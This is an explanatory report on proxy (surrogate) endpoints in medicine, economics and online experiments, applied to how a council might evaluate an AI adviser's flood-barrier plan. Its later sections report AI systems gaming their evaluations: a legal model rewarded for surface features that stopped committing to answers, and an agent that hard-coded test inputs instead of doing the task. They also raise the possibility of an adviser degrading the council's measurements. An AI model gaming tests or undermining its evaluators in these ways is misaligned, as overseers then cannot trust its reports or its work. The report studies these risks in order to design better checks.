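The council can use this year's harbour contracts to test the adviser, but to test the barrier before 2076 it would need an early measurement that predicts how the district will fare later. Medical researchers have long used such measurements. A proxy endpoint, which doctors usually call a surrogate endpoint, is an early measurement used in place of the final outcome, such as tumour size in place of survival. Some proxies have helped good drugs reach patients years sooner, and others have made deadly drugs look helpful.

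### Why doctors don't wait

The final outcomes in medicine are how patients feel, how well they function and how long they live, and these can take years to measure. In early HER2-positive breast cancer, for example, it takes about 13 years for 20% of patients to die, but only about 6 for 20% to die or relapse (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022, *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*). A trial that counts relapses as well as deaths can therefore finish in about half the time.

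Proxies also make trials smaller. In trials of HIV and hepatitis drugs, serious illness develops slowly, so researchers need many participants to see a difference. *Clinical trial simulation of antiviral drugs* explains that measuring the virus in every participant's blood lets researchers detect an effect with fewer people and at lower cost.

### Prentice's criteria

A measurement can predict death without being a good proxy. Grey hair predicts death, but dyeing it doesn't help anyone live longer. Prentice set a stricter standard in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). By his definition, a measurement is a surrogate only if testing whether a treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the final outcome.

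To apply this, let Z be the treatment, S the proxy and Y the final outcome. Researchers usually check four conditions, which *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, gives in words:

- The treatment changes the final outcome: P(Y | Z) ≠ P(Y)
- The treatment changes the proxy: P(S | Z) ≠ P(S)
- The proxy predicts the final outcome: P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y)
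- Once we know the proxy, the treatment tells us nothing more about the outcome: P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

Here P(Y | Z) means the probability of each outcome among people who had treatment Z. Prentice's own version uses the rate at which patients fall ill or die over time (Weir and Taylor, 2022, *Informed decision‐making*), but the idea is the same. The last condition matters most. It holds only if the proxy captures the drug's whole effect on survival.

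It is very hard to establish that a proxy captures a drug's whole effect on survival. Researchers usually test whether the drug has any statistically significant effect left after they allow for the proxy. In a small trial, even a large remaining effect can go undetected, which makes the proxy look better. Researchers also need a drug they already know changes survival, and a proxy that works for that drug may not work for the next one. Molenberghs et al. (2002) add that Prentice's criteria match his definition of a surrogate exactly only when the endpoints are yes-or-no. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for people planning trials, describes the criteria as important in concept but of limited use in practice.

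### How a drug can improve the proxy and shorten life

A hypothetical trial shows what can go wrong. Researchers give a heart drug to 1,000 patients and a placebo to another 1,000, then record whether each patient's heart reading is good or bad.

| Group | Reading | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | Good | 300 | 15 | 5% |
| Placebo | Bad | 700 | 105 | 15% |
| Placebo | All | 1,000 | 120 | 12% |
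| Drug | Good | 800 | 96 | 12% |
| Drug | Bad | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| Drug | All | 1,000 | 146 | 14.6% |

In both groups, patients with good readings are much more likely to survive, and the drug raises the share of good readings from 30% to 80%. Someone who knew only the placebo group's death rates would expect the drug to cut deaths from 120 to 70 (5% of 800 plus 15% of 200). Instead, deaths rise to 146 because the drug also does harm that the reading doesn't reflect. Checking Prentice's last condition would reveal the problem, because 5% of patients with good readings die on the placebo and 12% die on the drug, but the 12% can't be calculated until those deaths have occurred.

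A treatment can improve a proxy that is associated with better outcomes and still make the outcome worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that this can happen even when the proxy affects the outcome. For example, suppose a better proxy reading adds a year of life for 80% of patients and takes away two years for the other 20%, an average gain of 0.4 years. A drug that improves the reading only in that 20% will shorten life by an average of 0.4 years across all patients.

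*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox: better readings go with better outcomes, the drug shifts readings upwards across the whole range, and patients on the drug do at least as well as other patients with the same reading. Checking the third condition requires data on final outcomes. Even a drug that meets these conditions on average can harm some people whose own readings improve. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) reviews recent work on this problem.

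Buyse and colleagues describe two ways a proxy can mislead besides harmful side effects. First, healthier patients tend to have both better readings and longer lives, so the two can be correlated even if changing the reading doesn't prolong life. Second, doctors react to the proxy. If a breast tumour hasn't disappeared by the time of surgery, they may give stronger treatment afterwards. A drug that clears fewer tumours can then have the same survival rate as a better one, because more of its patients got the extra treatment. Similarly, a city that adds pumps whenever an early measure looks bad would make its own evidence harder to interpret.

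### Testing a proxy across many trials

Statisticians now prefer to compare whole trials instead of individual patients. For each trial, they estimate the drug's effect on the proxy, α, and its effect on the final outcome, β. They then draw the best straight line through these pairs and calculate

R² = 1 − (variation of β around the line ÷ total variation of β)

An R² of 1 means that the effect on the proxy predicts the effect on the outcome perfectly, and 0 means that it doesn't help at all. Buyse and colleagues report these results for cancer:

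| Cancer | Proxy | Final outcome | Trials | Patients | R² (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operable breast cancer | No cancer left at surgery | Survival without relapse or similar events | 12 | 11,955 | 0.03 (0–0.25) |
| HER2-positive breast cancer | Survival without relapse | Survival | 8 | 21,480 | 0.85 (0.67–1.00) |
| Advanced colorectal cancer, earlier analysis | Survival without the cancer growing | Survival | 10 | 1,744 | 0.98 (0.88–1.00) |
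| Advanced colorectal cancer, later analysis | Survival without the cancer growing | Survival | 22 | 16,762 | 0.46 (0.24–0.68) |

The proxy in the top row, having no cancer left at surgery, seems to predict outcomes very well when we compare patients. Those with no cancer left had a 56% lower rate of relapse and other bad events than those with some left. Yet the drugs that cleared more tumours were hardly any better at preventing relapse. Critics objected that there were only 12 trials and that they compared very different treatments. These are fair reasons to doubt the exact figure, but even the top of the interval leaves three-quarters of the variation unexplained.

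The colorectal figures show that a good proxy can become unreliable. Delaying the cancer's growth predicted longer survival almost perfectly when patients had few treatments left to try afterwards. Once better treatments became available, survival depended more on what happened after the cancer grew, and the proxy predicted it much less well. A proxy can also fail for a new type of drug, which may affect survival in ways that older drugs didn't.

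In this kind of test, the number of trials matters more than the number of patients. The later colorectal analysis included nearly 17,000 patients but only 22 trials, and its interval is still wide. Weir and Taylor describe a way to allow for this uncertainty, the surrogate threshold effect, which is the smallest improvement in the proxy that supports a prediction of real benefit. Suppose past trials suggest that each month's delay in a cancer's growth adds half a month of life, with the total gain uncertain by two months either way. A new drug would then have to delay growth by more than four months before doctors could be fairly confident that it lengthens life at all.

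### The heart drugs that suppressed the wrong danger

The best-known failure of a proxy involved extra heartbeats after a heart attack. Many patients have them, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, so they seemed likely to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this idea under favorable conditions, admitting only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress. Researchers then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo.

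NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo (3.5%). The drugs were meant to prevent deaths from abnormal heart rhythms but made them about 2.6 times as common, with 43 on the drugs and 16 on the placebo. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that researchers stopped testing a third drug, moricizine, early because too many patients died in the first two weeks and a long-term benefit looked unlikely.

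Watching for milder problems wouldn't have revealed the danger, because fainting, heart failure and further non-fatal heart attacks were about equally common with and without encainide and flecainide. Doctors expected some of these patients to die anyway, so without the placebo group they could easily have blamed the extra deaths on heart disease, and a city with one barrier has no equivalent group for comparison.

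### Cholesterol, which worked for some drugs

Statins lower LDL cholesterol, and large trials confirmed that they also prevent heart attacks and save lives. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now accepts lower LDL as sufficient evidence to fully approve a drug, according to *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026), a report for the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review.

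Torcetrapib seemed to do even more, lowering LDL and raising HDL, the "good" cholesterol that tends to be higher in people with healthy hearts. Researchers gave 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease either torcetrapib with a statin or the statin alone. After a year on torcetrapib, patients' HDL was up 72% and their LDL was down 25%. But their rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events was 25% higher than in the statin-only group, and their death rate was 58% higher. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* reports absolute increases of 1.2 percentage points for these events and 0.4 points for deaths over a median of 550 days.

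Torcetrapib raised blood pressure and lowered potassium in the blood, which suggests it caused harm unrelated to cholesterol. Researchers couldn't rule out that the way it raised HDL was also harmful. Niacin, an older drug, also improved both LDL and HDL cholesterol, but *Evidence-based goals in LDL-C reduction* notes that adding it to statins did not reduce heart disease or deaths in two more recent trials.

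A proxy's track record therefore applies only to particular ways of changing the proxy. For example, the share of homes that insurers will cover might be a good sign of safety in cities that build flood defences, but a council could also raise that share by subsidising insurers, which would not reduce flooding.

### Viral load in HIV

HIV is the clearest success for early measures. By the mid-1990s, the FDA was already using them to approve HIV drugs provisionally, but full approval usually required trials that counted illness and deaths. FDA's *Antiretroviral Drugs Using Plasma HIV RNA Measurements* (2002) recounts how scientists from companies, universities and government then pooled data on more than 5,000 patients in multiple trials. Patients whose viral load (the amount of virus in the blood) fell early were clearly less likely to become sicker or die. This held across different stages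 of the disease and different treatments.

In July 1997, an advisory committee agreed that viral load could support both provisional and full approval of HIV drugs. The FDA proposed 24 weeks of lower viral load for provisional approval and at least 48 for full approval. The committee also wanted the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, to change in a consistent direction.

Even viral load was an imperfect proxy. Across 16 trials of one early class of HIV drugs, each tenfold fall in viral load after 24 weeks went with a 51% lower risk of AIDS or death. But the difference in viral load between two treatments did not precisely predict the difference in how many patients became ill.

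Viral load probably worked better as a proxy than extra heartbeats did because the virus causes the disease and the drugs attack the virus directly. The early trials also had real outcomes to compare with viral load, since untreated HIV killed people quickly enough for researchers to validate the proxy within a few years. Researchers could not validate a proxy for a sea wall's performance over 50 years that quickly.

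### The record of accelerated approval

In 1992, after the HIV crisis had shown how slow ordinary trials could be, the FDA created a route called accelerated approval. It allows companies to sell a drug for a serious condition if the drug improves a proxy that is "reasonably likely" to predict real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. The FDA grants full approval if the trial succeeds and can withdraw the drug if it fails.

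In a study published in *JAMA* in 2024, Edward Cliff and colleagues followed 46 uses of cancer drugs for more than five years each. The FDA had granted all of them accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. According to the American Association for Cancer Research's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*, 43% had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life, yet 63% had full approval. Another 22% had left the market, and 15% were still in trials after a median of 6.3 years.

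Twenty uses had shown a benefit and 29 had full approval, so at least nine had full approval without a proven gain in survival or quality of life. Maestro Database's *Clinical benefit and regulatory outcomes of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval* (2024) helps explain why. The FDA was often confirming one proxy with another, since 29 of 48 full approvals in the larger group of drugs approved up to 2023 still relied on proxies.

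*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) covered the years 1992 to 2022. Of 102 confirmatory trials behind full approvals, 34 (33%) showed longer survival. This count excludes 30 uses that had been withdrawn, and if none of those lengthened life, the share falls to 26%. Only 35 of the 102 trials had reported on quality of life, and 14 of those showed an improvement.

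Some of the other drugs may still have helped patients. Patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which can hide a gain in survival. Tibau and colleagues could rate 98 of the trials on a European scale that also considers quality of life and side effects, and 46 of those showed a high benefit. Still, a doctor who assumed that a cancer drug would lengthen life because it shrank tumours would often have had no evidence that it did, even years later.

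The benefits were also very uneven. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimated the effects of early access on 178,708 patients in Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. About 45% took drugs for uses with a proven survival benefit, while 17% took drugs for uses that later lost their approval. Patients gained an estimated 76,164 years of life, or about five months each, but three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68% of those years.

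Proxies for brain diseases have been less reliable. Many researchers believe that plaques of a protein called amyloid cause Alzheimer's disease, so the FDA accepts plaque removal as a proxy. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that companies tested eight plaque-clearing antibodies in large trials, and only two of the antibodies showed any sign of slowing mental decline.

A regulator can also lower its own standard. Before the FDA approved Exondys 51, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, key staff thought patients would need at least 10% of the normal level of a missing protein for the protein to be a convincing proxy. The drug produced less than 1%, and the FDA approved it anyway. If the council names an early measure, it should also write down how large a change would count as success.

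### The rules since 2022

Congress tightened the rules for accelerated approval in late 2022, after the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm despite weak evidence that it helped patients. Under the present rules, as Kaltenboeck and colleagues describe them, the FDA can require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and companies must report progress every 180 days instead of once a year. The FDA also has a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs and asks companies to state on the label that the benefit is uncertain.

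Starting confirmatory trials early seems to speed up full approval. In Tibau and colleagues' data, drugs whose confirmatory trial had begun before accelerated approval reached full approval in a median of 2.8 years, compared with 5.6 years for the others. Part of that gap may exist because companies with better drugs start sooner. But late trials also struggle to recruit, because few patients will risk getting a placebo once they can buy the drug. The lymphoma drug Folotyn went on sale in 2009 without a confirmatory trial under way, and its new trial isn't due to finish until 2030.

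Withdrawals have become more common too. The FDA withdrew approval for six cancer uses between 1999 and 2021 and for 25 more by April 2026, mostly by asking the company to give up the approval. When a company fought withdrawal under the old rules, the process took 11 months for the breast cancer use of Avastin and 30 months for Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. The one contested withdrawal under the new rules took seven months.

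The FDA still has no process for reconsidering a proxy after a drug fails its confirmatory trial. It can withdraw the drug and let the next company use the same proxy.

### The case for approving drugs early

Supporters of accelerated approval can point to patients who would have died waiting. HIV drugs reached patients through this route, and so did imatinib, which greatly improved the outlook for people with chronic myeloid leukaemia. The manufacturer of the cancer drug Keytruda says the route made it available about three years sooner. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that patients on most of the drugs studied did better in ordinary practice than patients on existing treatments. Its first author works for Genentech, which sells cancer drugs, and the patients were not randomly assigned to treatments,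 so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

Some errors are also the price of speed. Say that a share p of early approvals turn out to work, patients get those drugs D years sooner, and the failures stay on sale for W years. If every drug has the same number of users, early approval does more good than harm when

p × D × b > (1 − p) × W × h

where b is the yearly benefit of a good drug and h is the yearly harm of a bad one. If p is 43%, D is 3 years and W is 3.6 years, early approval comes out ahead as long as h is less than about 0.6 times b. Cliff and colleagues found that withdrawals used to take 9.9 years. At that speed, h would have to be less than about 0.2 times b. Quick withdrawal therefore makes it reasonable to accept much weaker evidence at the start.

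Sometimes researchers can't run a trial that measures the final outcome. Fewer than 150 people in the United States have Barth syndrome, a genetic disease that weakens the heart, so the FDA accepted muscle strength as a proxy when it approved a drug for the disease in 2025. In HIV trials, patients and doctors became unwilling to continue a treatment after the virus returned just so researchers could see who fell ill. Treatment had also made deaths so rare that a trial measuring them would have needed a huge number of participants.

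This argument is strong for HIV because the pooled trials had already tested the proxy. Without such evidence, it can be dangerous. A doctor who believed that suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives could have called CAST's placebo group unethical, but the patients in that group were safer. The size of the effect on the proxy also matters. People from drug companies, insurers and patient groups told Kaltenboeck and colleagues that a large change in the proxy was a good sign that a drug would later be shown to work, and a small change was a bad sign.

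### What the council would need to copy medicine

The council has only one estuary, so it cannot test a proxy across many randomised trials as medical researchers can. Even if it found 22 other cities to compare, one for each trial in the later colorectal analysis, none of them would have chosen its flood defences at random.

The FDA can also make companies find out whether their drugs work, but no one can make the adviser's developer return in 2041 to check the barrier's costs, and the model that gave the advice will have been retired long before then. A future council could decide that an evaluation is too expensive or embarrassing. The present council could set aside money and name an outside body to do the evaluation, though its successors might still cancel the arrangement.

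The biggest difference is the power to withdraw. When a drug fails, doctors can stop prescribing it, and most of the money for future treatment is still unspent. The council can stop using a bad adviser, but it can't recover the 6 billion it spent on a finished barrier. In the formula for early approval, W would be the whole life of the barrier. Conditional permission can therefore work for policy only where a decision can be at least partly reversed.

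Even with these advantages, fewer than half of the cancer uses in Cliff and colleagues' study had shown a benefit that patients would notice. The council should expect an untested early measure to be less reliable than that. It can improve its chances by combining several early measures into a surrogate index, a single prediction of the long-run result based on older data from other places.

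## Building early measures for policies and strategies

Economists developed the surrogate index for policies that take decades to work, such as smaller school classes meant to raise pupils' earnings as adults. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, estimate such effects early by combining two sets of data. Data from a recent experiment show who received the policy and how they were doing soon afterwards, and older data show how people with similar early results fared in the long run.

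### From early results to a long-run estimate

Let Z be 1 for people who receive the policy and 0 for everyone else. S is their early measurements, X is their background (such as age and schooling), and Y is the long-run outcome. The method has three steps:

1. In the older data, find the average long-run outcome for people with each combination of early measurements and background: m(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].
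2. Use m to predict the long-run outcome of everyone in the recent experiment. This prediction is the surrogate index.
3. Subtract the average prediction for people without the policy from the average for people with it.

Suppose a training programme raises employment by 6 percentage points after three years. In older data, each extra percentage point of employment goes with 0.5% higher earnings after 30 years. The index therefore predicts that the programme will raise earnings by 6 × 0.5% = 3%, 27 years before anyone can check. With several early measures, researchers multiply the programme's effect on each by a weight estimated from the older data, then add up the results.

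The estimate is right if three assumptions hold. In symbols, ⊥ means "is unrelated to" and | means "among people with the same".

- People with and without the policy were alike at the start, apart from differences in X: Z ⊥ (S(0), S(1), Y(0), Y(1)) | X. Here S(1) and Y(1) are a person's results with the policy, and S(0) and Y(0) are their results without it. A lottery makes this assumption true.
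- Once we know the early measures, the policy tells us nothing more about the outcome: Z ⊥ Y | S, X. This is surrogacy, the last of Prentice's conditions in medicine.
- The same early results lead to the same long-run outcomes in both sets of data: G ⊥ Y | S, X, where G is the data set a person belongs to. Athey and colleagues call this comparability.

The table shows how the 3% estimate can go wrong even after a perfect lottery.

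| What really happens | Assumption that fails | True effect on earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Training works only by raising employment | None | 3% |
| Training also raises pay within the same jobs by 2% | Surrogacy | 5% |
| Trainees take the first job on offer and give up college, which cuts later pay by 4% | Surrogacy | −1% |
| Healthy people both find work and earn more, so a point of employment really adds only 0.3% | Surrogacy | 1.8% |
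| Jobs now lead to shorter careers, so a point of employment adds only 0.2% | Comparability | 1.2% |

The employment figures after three years would look the same in all five cases. Athey and colleagues prove that researchers can't test the assumptions with the two sets of data alone, so they have to try the method on cases where they already know the long-run outcome.

### A job-training experiment in California

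Athey and colleagues used GAIN, a programme that helped Californians on welfare find work in the late 1980s. In Riverside, a lottery gave 4,405 people access to the programme and left 1,040 without it. Over the next nine years, the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. They set aside Riverside's later results and tried to predict this increase, using data on 13,725 people from three other parts of California as the "older" data.

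| Early data used | Surrogate index | Assuming the effect so far will last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 1.1 points | 4.9 points |
| 3 quarters | 4.2 points | 10.4 points |
| 6 quarters | 6.1 points | 11.7 points |
| 12 quarters | 6.5 points | 10.8 points |

The index was almost exactly right when it used six quarters of data on jobs, earnings and welfare payments. The programme's effect faded, so anyone who assumed the early effect would last would have overestimated the long-term effect by more than 80%.

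This was a fairly easy test, though. The nine-year average includes the first six quarters, so a sixth of the outcome was already known. The other places ran similar programmes in the same years, so their data was a much closer match than most older data will be. Researchers also had to wait nine years to learn that six quarters were enough. Athey and colleagues therefore want a public library of indices that have matched known long-run results, so that later studies can reuse them.

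The result also depends heavily on the assumptions. Without surrogacy, the same six quarters of data are consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. Comparability failed a direct test, since people in Riverside did slightly worse later than people elsewhere with the same early results. This failure barely affected the result here, but nobody could have known that in advance.

Early measures did much worse in a larger American training programme, the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA). The government judged the programme's centres by trainees' employment and pay when they left and 13 weeks later. *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2011) compared these measures with the results of a randomised trial at 16 centres. The measures did not predict how much the programme raised earnings and employment over 18 or 30 months, and some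 were higher where the gains were smaller.

The two findings are compatible because GAIN's index compared people with and without the programme, while the JTPA measures recorded only how trainees were doing. A trainee who would have found a job anyway improved a centre's score without benefiting from the programme.

### Trials lasting up to 20 years

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) ran the broadest test in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*. They took nine randomised trials of policies such as cash grants, psychotherapy and deworming in poorer countries, each with outcomes measured 5 to 20 years after treatment. They hid these long-run outcomes and estimated the effects with ten versions of the index.

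Every version of the index underestimated the true effect on average. The typical shortfall was about 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how much the outcome varies between people), or about half the average true effect of 0.105. The most likely reason is that the surveys didn't measure all the ways a program affects the outcome. For example, deworming might raise children's later income through social skills as well as schooling, so a survey that records only schooling would miss part of the gain.

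The index is not a reliable lower bound for a single policy, although Bernard and colleagues suggest treating it as a reasonable one. Its errors varied widely. In one of the best versions, they averaged −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.09. If the errors follow a bell curve, nearly 30% of estimates would be too high.

Other research gives reasons to expect overestimates. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) points out that people in the older data may have received further help later, in which case the index wrongly includes the benefits of that help as if they came from the early results. Similarly, cities whose sea walls did well at first may have attracted money for pumps. The council therefore can't correct an index just by doubling it.

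An index that closely fits the older data can still give a wrong estimate of a policy's effect. In the nine trials, the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes ranged from 0.02 to 0.92 and had no clear relationship with the error in the estimated effect. An index can predict well from things the policy doesn't change, such as a home's height above sea level.

The longest of these trials, on deworming in Kenya, followed people for 20 years, far short of the 50 years that matter for the barrier. The index had to cover an even shorter gap, because the early measures came some time after treatment. Bernard and colleagues couldn't tell whether errors grow with the gap. They also took the "older" data from the same trials' control groups, which made comparability much easier to satisfy than it would be in practice.

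### Thousands of short experiments online

Online companies have far more experiments to learn from, but over much shorter periods. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) covers 200 Netflix experiments that tested 1,098 changes to the company's personalisation software. It uses 14 days of data to predict the average result over 63 days.

The index and the full results led to the same conclusion (better, worse or no clear difference) about 95% of the time. But most changes made no clear difference, so always predicting that result would have been right about 80% of the time. Of the changes that would have passed on the index, 79% also passed after 63 days. These made up 65% of all the changes that passed after 63 days, and no change that passed on the index proved clearly harmful. This works well for Netflix, because missing some improvements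 matters little when a company can run more tests. But the full period was only 4.5 times as long as the early one. At that ratio, a 50-year forecast would need 11 years of early data.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports the views of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms. Most thought that early and late effects rarely point in opposite directions, though they agreed that the evidence is thin. In one exception, Facebook turned off several measures of content quality, including one for clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active than others by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. The experts concluded that validating an index of early measures requires at least some long experiments.

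They also warned that an index can look too certain, because its margin of error reflects sampling error but not the chance that an assumption is wrong. In the nine trials, the index's standard errors were about half the size of those from the long-run outcomes, even though its estimates were less accurate.

### What changes when the adviser knows the measure

The index was tested on policies that nobody had designed to score well on it. An adviser that expects to be judged on early measures may choose its plans with those measures in mind, and the measures may then become worse predictors of long-term outcomes, as Goodhart's law describes. In an example from Sigerson and colleagues, a company finds that people who use its app on day 7 tend to still use it on day 60, so it starts sending everyone a notification on day 7. More people open the app that day, but doing so is no longer a good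 predictor of use on day 60.

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four types, which *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Suppose the council judges plans by how many new homes they bring to the district within five years:

- Regressional: the plan with the highest forecast probably owes part of its lead to a lucky error in the forecast.
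- Extremal: a few hundred new homes may be a sign of confidence, but ten thousand would put many more people in the path of a flood.
- Causal: the city could sell land cheaply, which would bring new homes without making anyone safer.
- Adversarial: the adviser could look for loopholes, such as counting holiday flats as homes.

The regressional type affects even an honest adviser, and it gets worse as the adviser compares more plans. Suppose the true benefits of possible plans and the errors in the index each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 billion. If the adviser compares 10 plans, the winner will on average score 2.2 billion above a typical plan but be worth only 1.1 billion more. If it compares 1,000 plans, the winner will on average score 4.6 billion higher and be worth 2.3 billion more. The longer search still finds a better plan, but the score exaggerates that plan's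 advantage by twice as much. If some plans can raise the score without doing any good, a longer search can end with a worse plan.

Governments have seen human managers game performance measures. In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke (2004) proposed comparing a measure's correlation with the true goal before and after the measure becomes a target. A fall in the correlation suggests gaming, and their data from a public agency were consistent with such a fall. In *The Performance of Performance Standards*, Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues (2011) described three kinds of response to targets in job training. Some managers only changed the accounts, some raised their scores in ways that harmed the programme, and some did useful work in place of more valuable work.

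AI systems can respond in similar ways. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model that was trained with a reward for surface features of its answers. The model became wordier, used more citations and jargon, and stopped committing to an answer. The paper proves that a model does best by refusing to commit under any such reward that doesn't penalize refusing. A council that gives high marks to reports that look thorough could end up with an adviser that never clearly recommends anything.

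### Whether a more capable adviser finds the gap sooner

This view has some theoretical and experimental support. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that an imperfect measure can improve the results of an agent with limited abilities but leads to catastrophe when a sufficiently capable agent maximises it. In one coding environment, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that models began to exploit the measure only above a certain size.

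But capable systems are also better at doing what the measure was meant to encourage. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 30 programming tasks, from a small file reader to a whole operating system. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Nearly all the agents' programs passed the visible tests, but their results on the hidden tests differed widely. Stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden scores.

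This doesn't prove that stronger models cheat less, because a weak model can fail the hidden tests by being bad at programming. Even the strongest models had some gap, and more time to search sometimes widened it. One agent wrote a 2,900-line program that stored the test inputs instead of doing the task. The gaps also grew with the size of the task. The largest gap was 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. A plan for an estuary is more like the large programs, because a few early measures cover only a small part of what could go wrong.

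### Choosing measures for a barrier

A useful early measure should change within a few years, be part of how the barrier is supposed to help, and be hard to improve in any other way. Few measures meet the last condition, so the council should pair each measure with another that would show whether an improvement is artificial.

| Early measure | What it should show | How it could improve without real benefit | What would expose this |
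|---|---|---|---|
| Water level inside the barrier during surges | The barrier works | Operators test it only in mild storms | A log of every storm and every failed closure |
| Share of homes with flood insurance | Insurers see less risk | The city subsidises premiums | Premiums before the subsidy |
| New homes in the district | People expect it to last | The city sells land cheaply | Share of homes occupied all year |
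| Maintenance finished on time | The barrier will keep working | Managers drop difficult jobs from the schedule | Inspections by another city's engineers |

To turn these measures into an index, the council would need records from other coastal cities showing how they related to flood losses decades later. Those cities didn't choose their defences by lottery, and the sea was rising more slowly, so the index would probably violate at least two of the three assumptions. An index would be more reliable for smaller parts of the plan. For example, if the city can't fund flood-proofing grants for every home, it can choose streets by lottery and compare them with the rest.

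### Keeping the measures honest

Someone other than the adviser should choose the measures and keep some of them secret until the advice is final. *SpecBench* provides good evidence for this, because its visible tests alone would have made almost every agent look excellent. But once the council uses a hidden measure to give the adviser feedback, the adviser can start to aim for it.

Using several measures with different weaknesses should also help, but only if each captures something that the others miss. Athey and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts clicks but doesn't make people want the product. Also measuring how long visitors stay on the website makes it harder to mistake clickbait for real interest. The benefit was small in the nine long trials, though, where the average shortfall was 0.059 standard deviations with the single best measure and 0.049 with all of them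 in a simple regression.

A capable adviser might also weaken the measuring system. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) conjectures that adding measures could then become self-defeating, because the agent might degrade them faster than people can improve them. Although this is unproven, it is a good reason not to let the adviser decide who runs the tide gauges or which surveys to cancel.

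Later audits can show whether a measure still works. Netflix tested possible decision rules on 123 past experiments before it adopted a new measure, according to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025). The council could do the same with old flood projects, then use Courty and Marschke's comparison to see whether the measure became less informative after advisers learned about it. The council would need to repeat these audits, because in the history of American job training that Courty describes, officials set measures, local managers learned to game them, officials revised the measures, and the gaming could begin again.

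Even good early measures will come too late to inform the decision to build, because the barrier won't be tested by a storm until about 2036. Before signing the contract, the council can use early results only from other cities or from its own small trials.

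## Checks that need no outcome

The council can also check the advice itself before signing anything. It can test whether the adviser's probabilities are consistent with each other, whether the recommendation changes when it shouldn't, whether other skilled forecasters would agree, and whether the reasoning holds up under criticism.

These checks are better at exposing bad advice than at confirming good advice. Suppose 90% of sound recommendations pass a check, but so do 60% of unsound ones. If the council initially gives a recommendation a 50% chance of being sound, a pass should raise that chance to 60%, while a failure should lower it to 20%. These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones for advice about distant decades.

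### Probabilities that contradict each other

Probabilities are coherent if one consistent picture of the future could produce all of them. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that this is true exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them, which is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens.

Suppose the council asks its adviser about sea level in 2071–2075 in three separate conversations. The adviser gives a 45% chance of a rise of 50 to 80 centimetres, a 25% chance of a larger rise, and an 80% chance of a rise of at least 50 centimetres. The first two should add up to the third, but they come to only 70%. A gambler can treat the probabilities as prices for tickets that pay 100, buying the first two and selling the third:

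| Bet | Paid or received now | Rise under 50 cm | Rise of 50–80 cm | Rise over 80 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy "50–80 cm" | −45 | 0 | +100 | 0 |
| Buy "over 80 cm" | −25 | 0 | 0 | +100 |
| Sell "at least 50 cm" | +80 | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| Profit, including the first column | | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The gambler makes 10 whatever happens to the sea. At least one of the three probabilities must be wrong, though we can't tell which from the bets. If the adviser had said 55% instead of 45%, it would have passed the check, but all three figures could still be far too high.

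Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, ran this kind of test on 15 models. For each of 100 stock-and-date pairs, they asked for 14 related probabilities, such as the chance that the next day's return would fall inside or outside a certain range. They put each question in a separate conversation, then calculated the largest profit a gambler could guarantee per unit staked. That profit also measures how far the probabilities are from coherent. In the sea-level example it is 3.3%, because moving each of the three probabilities by 3.3 percentage points would remove the contradiction.

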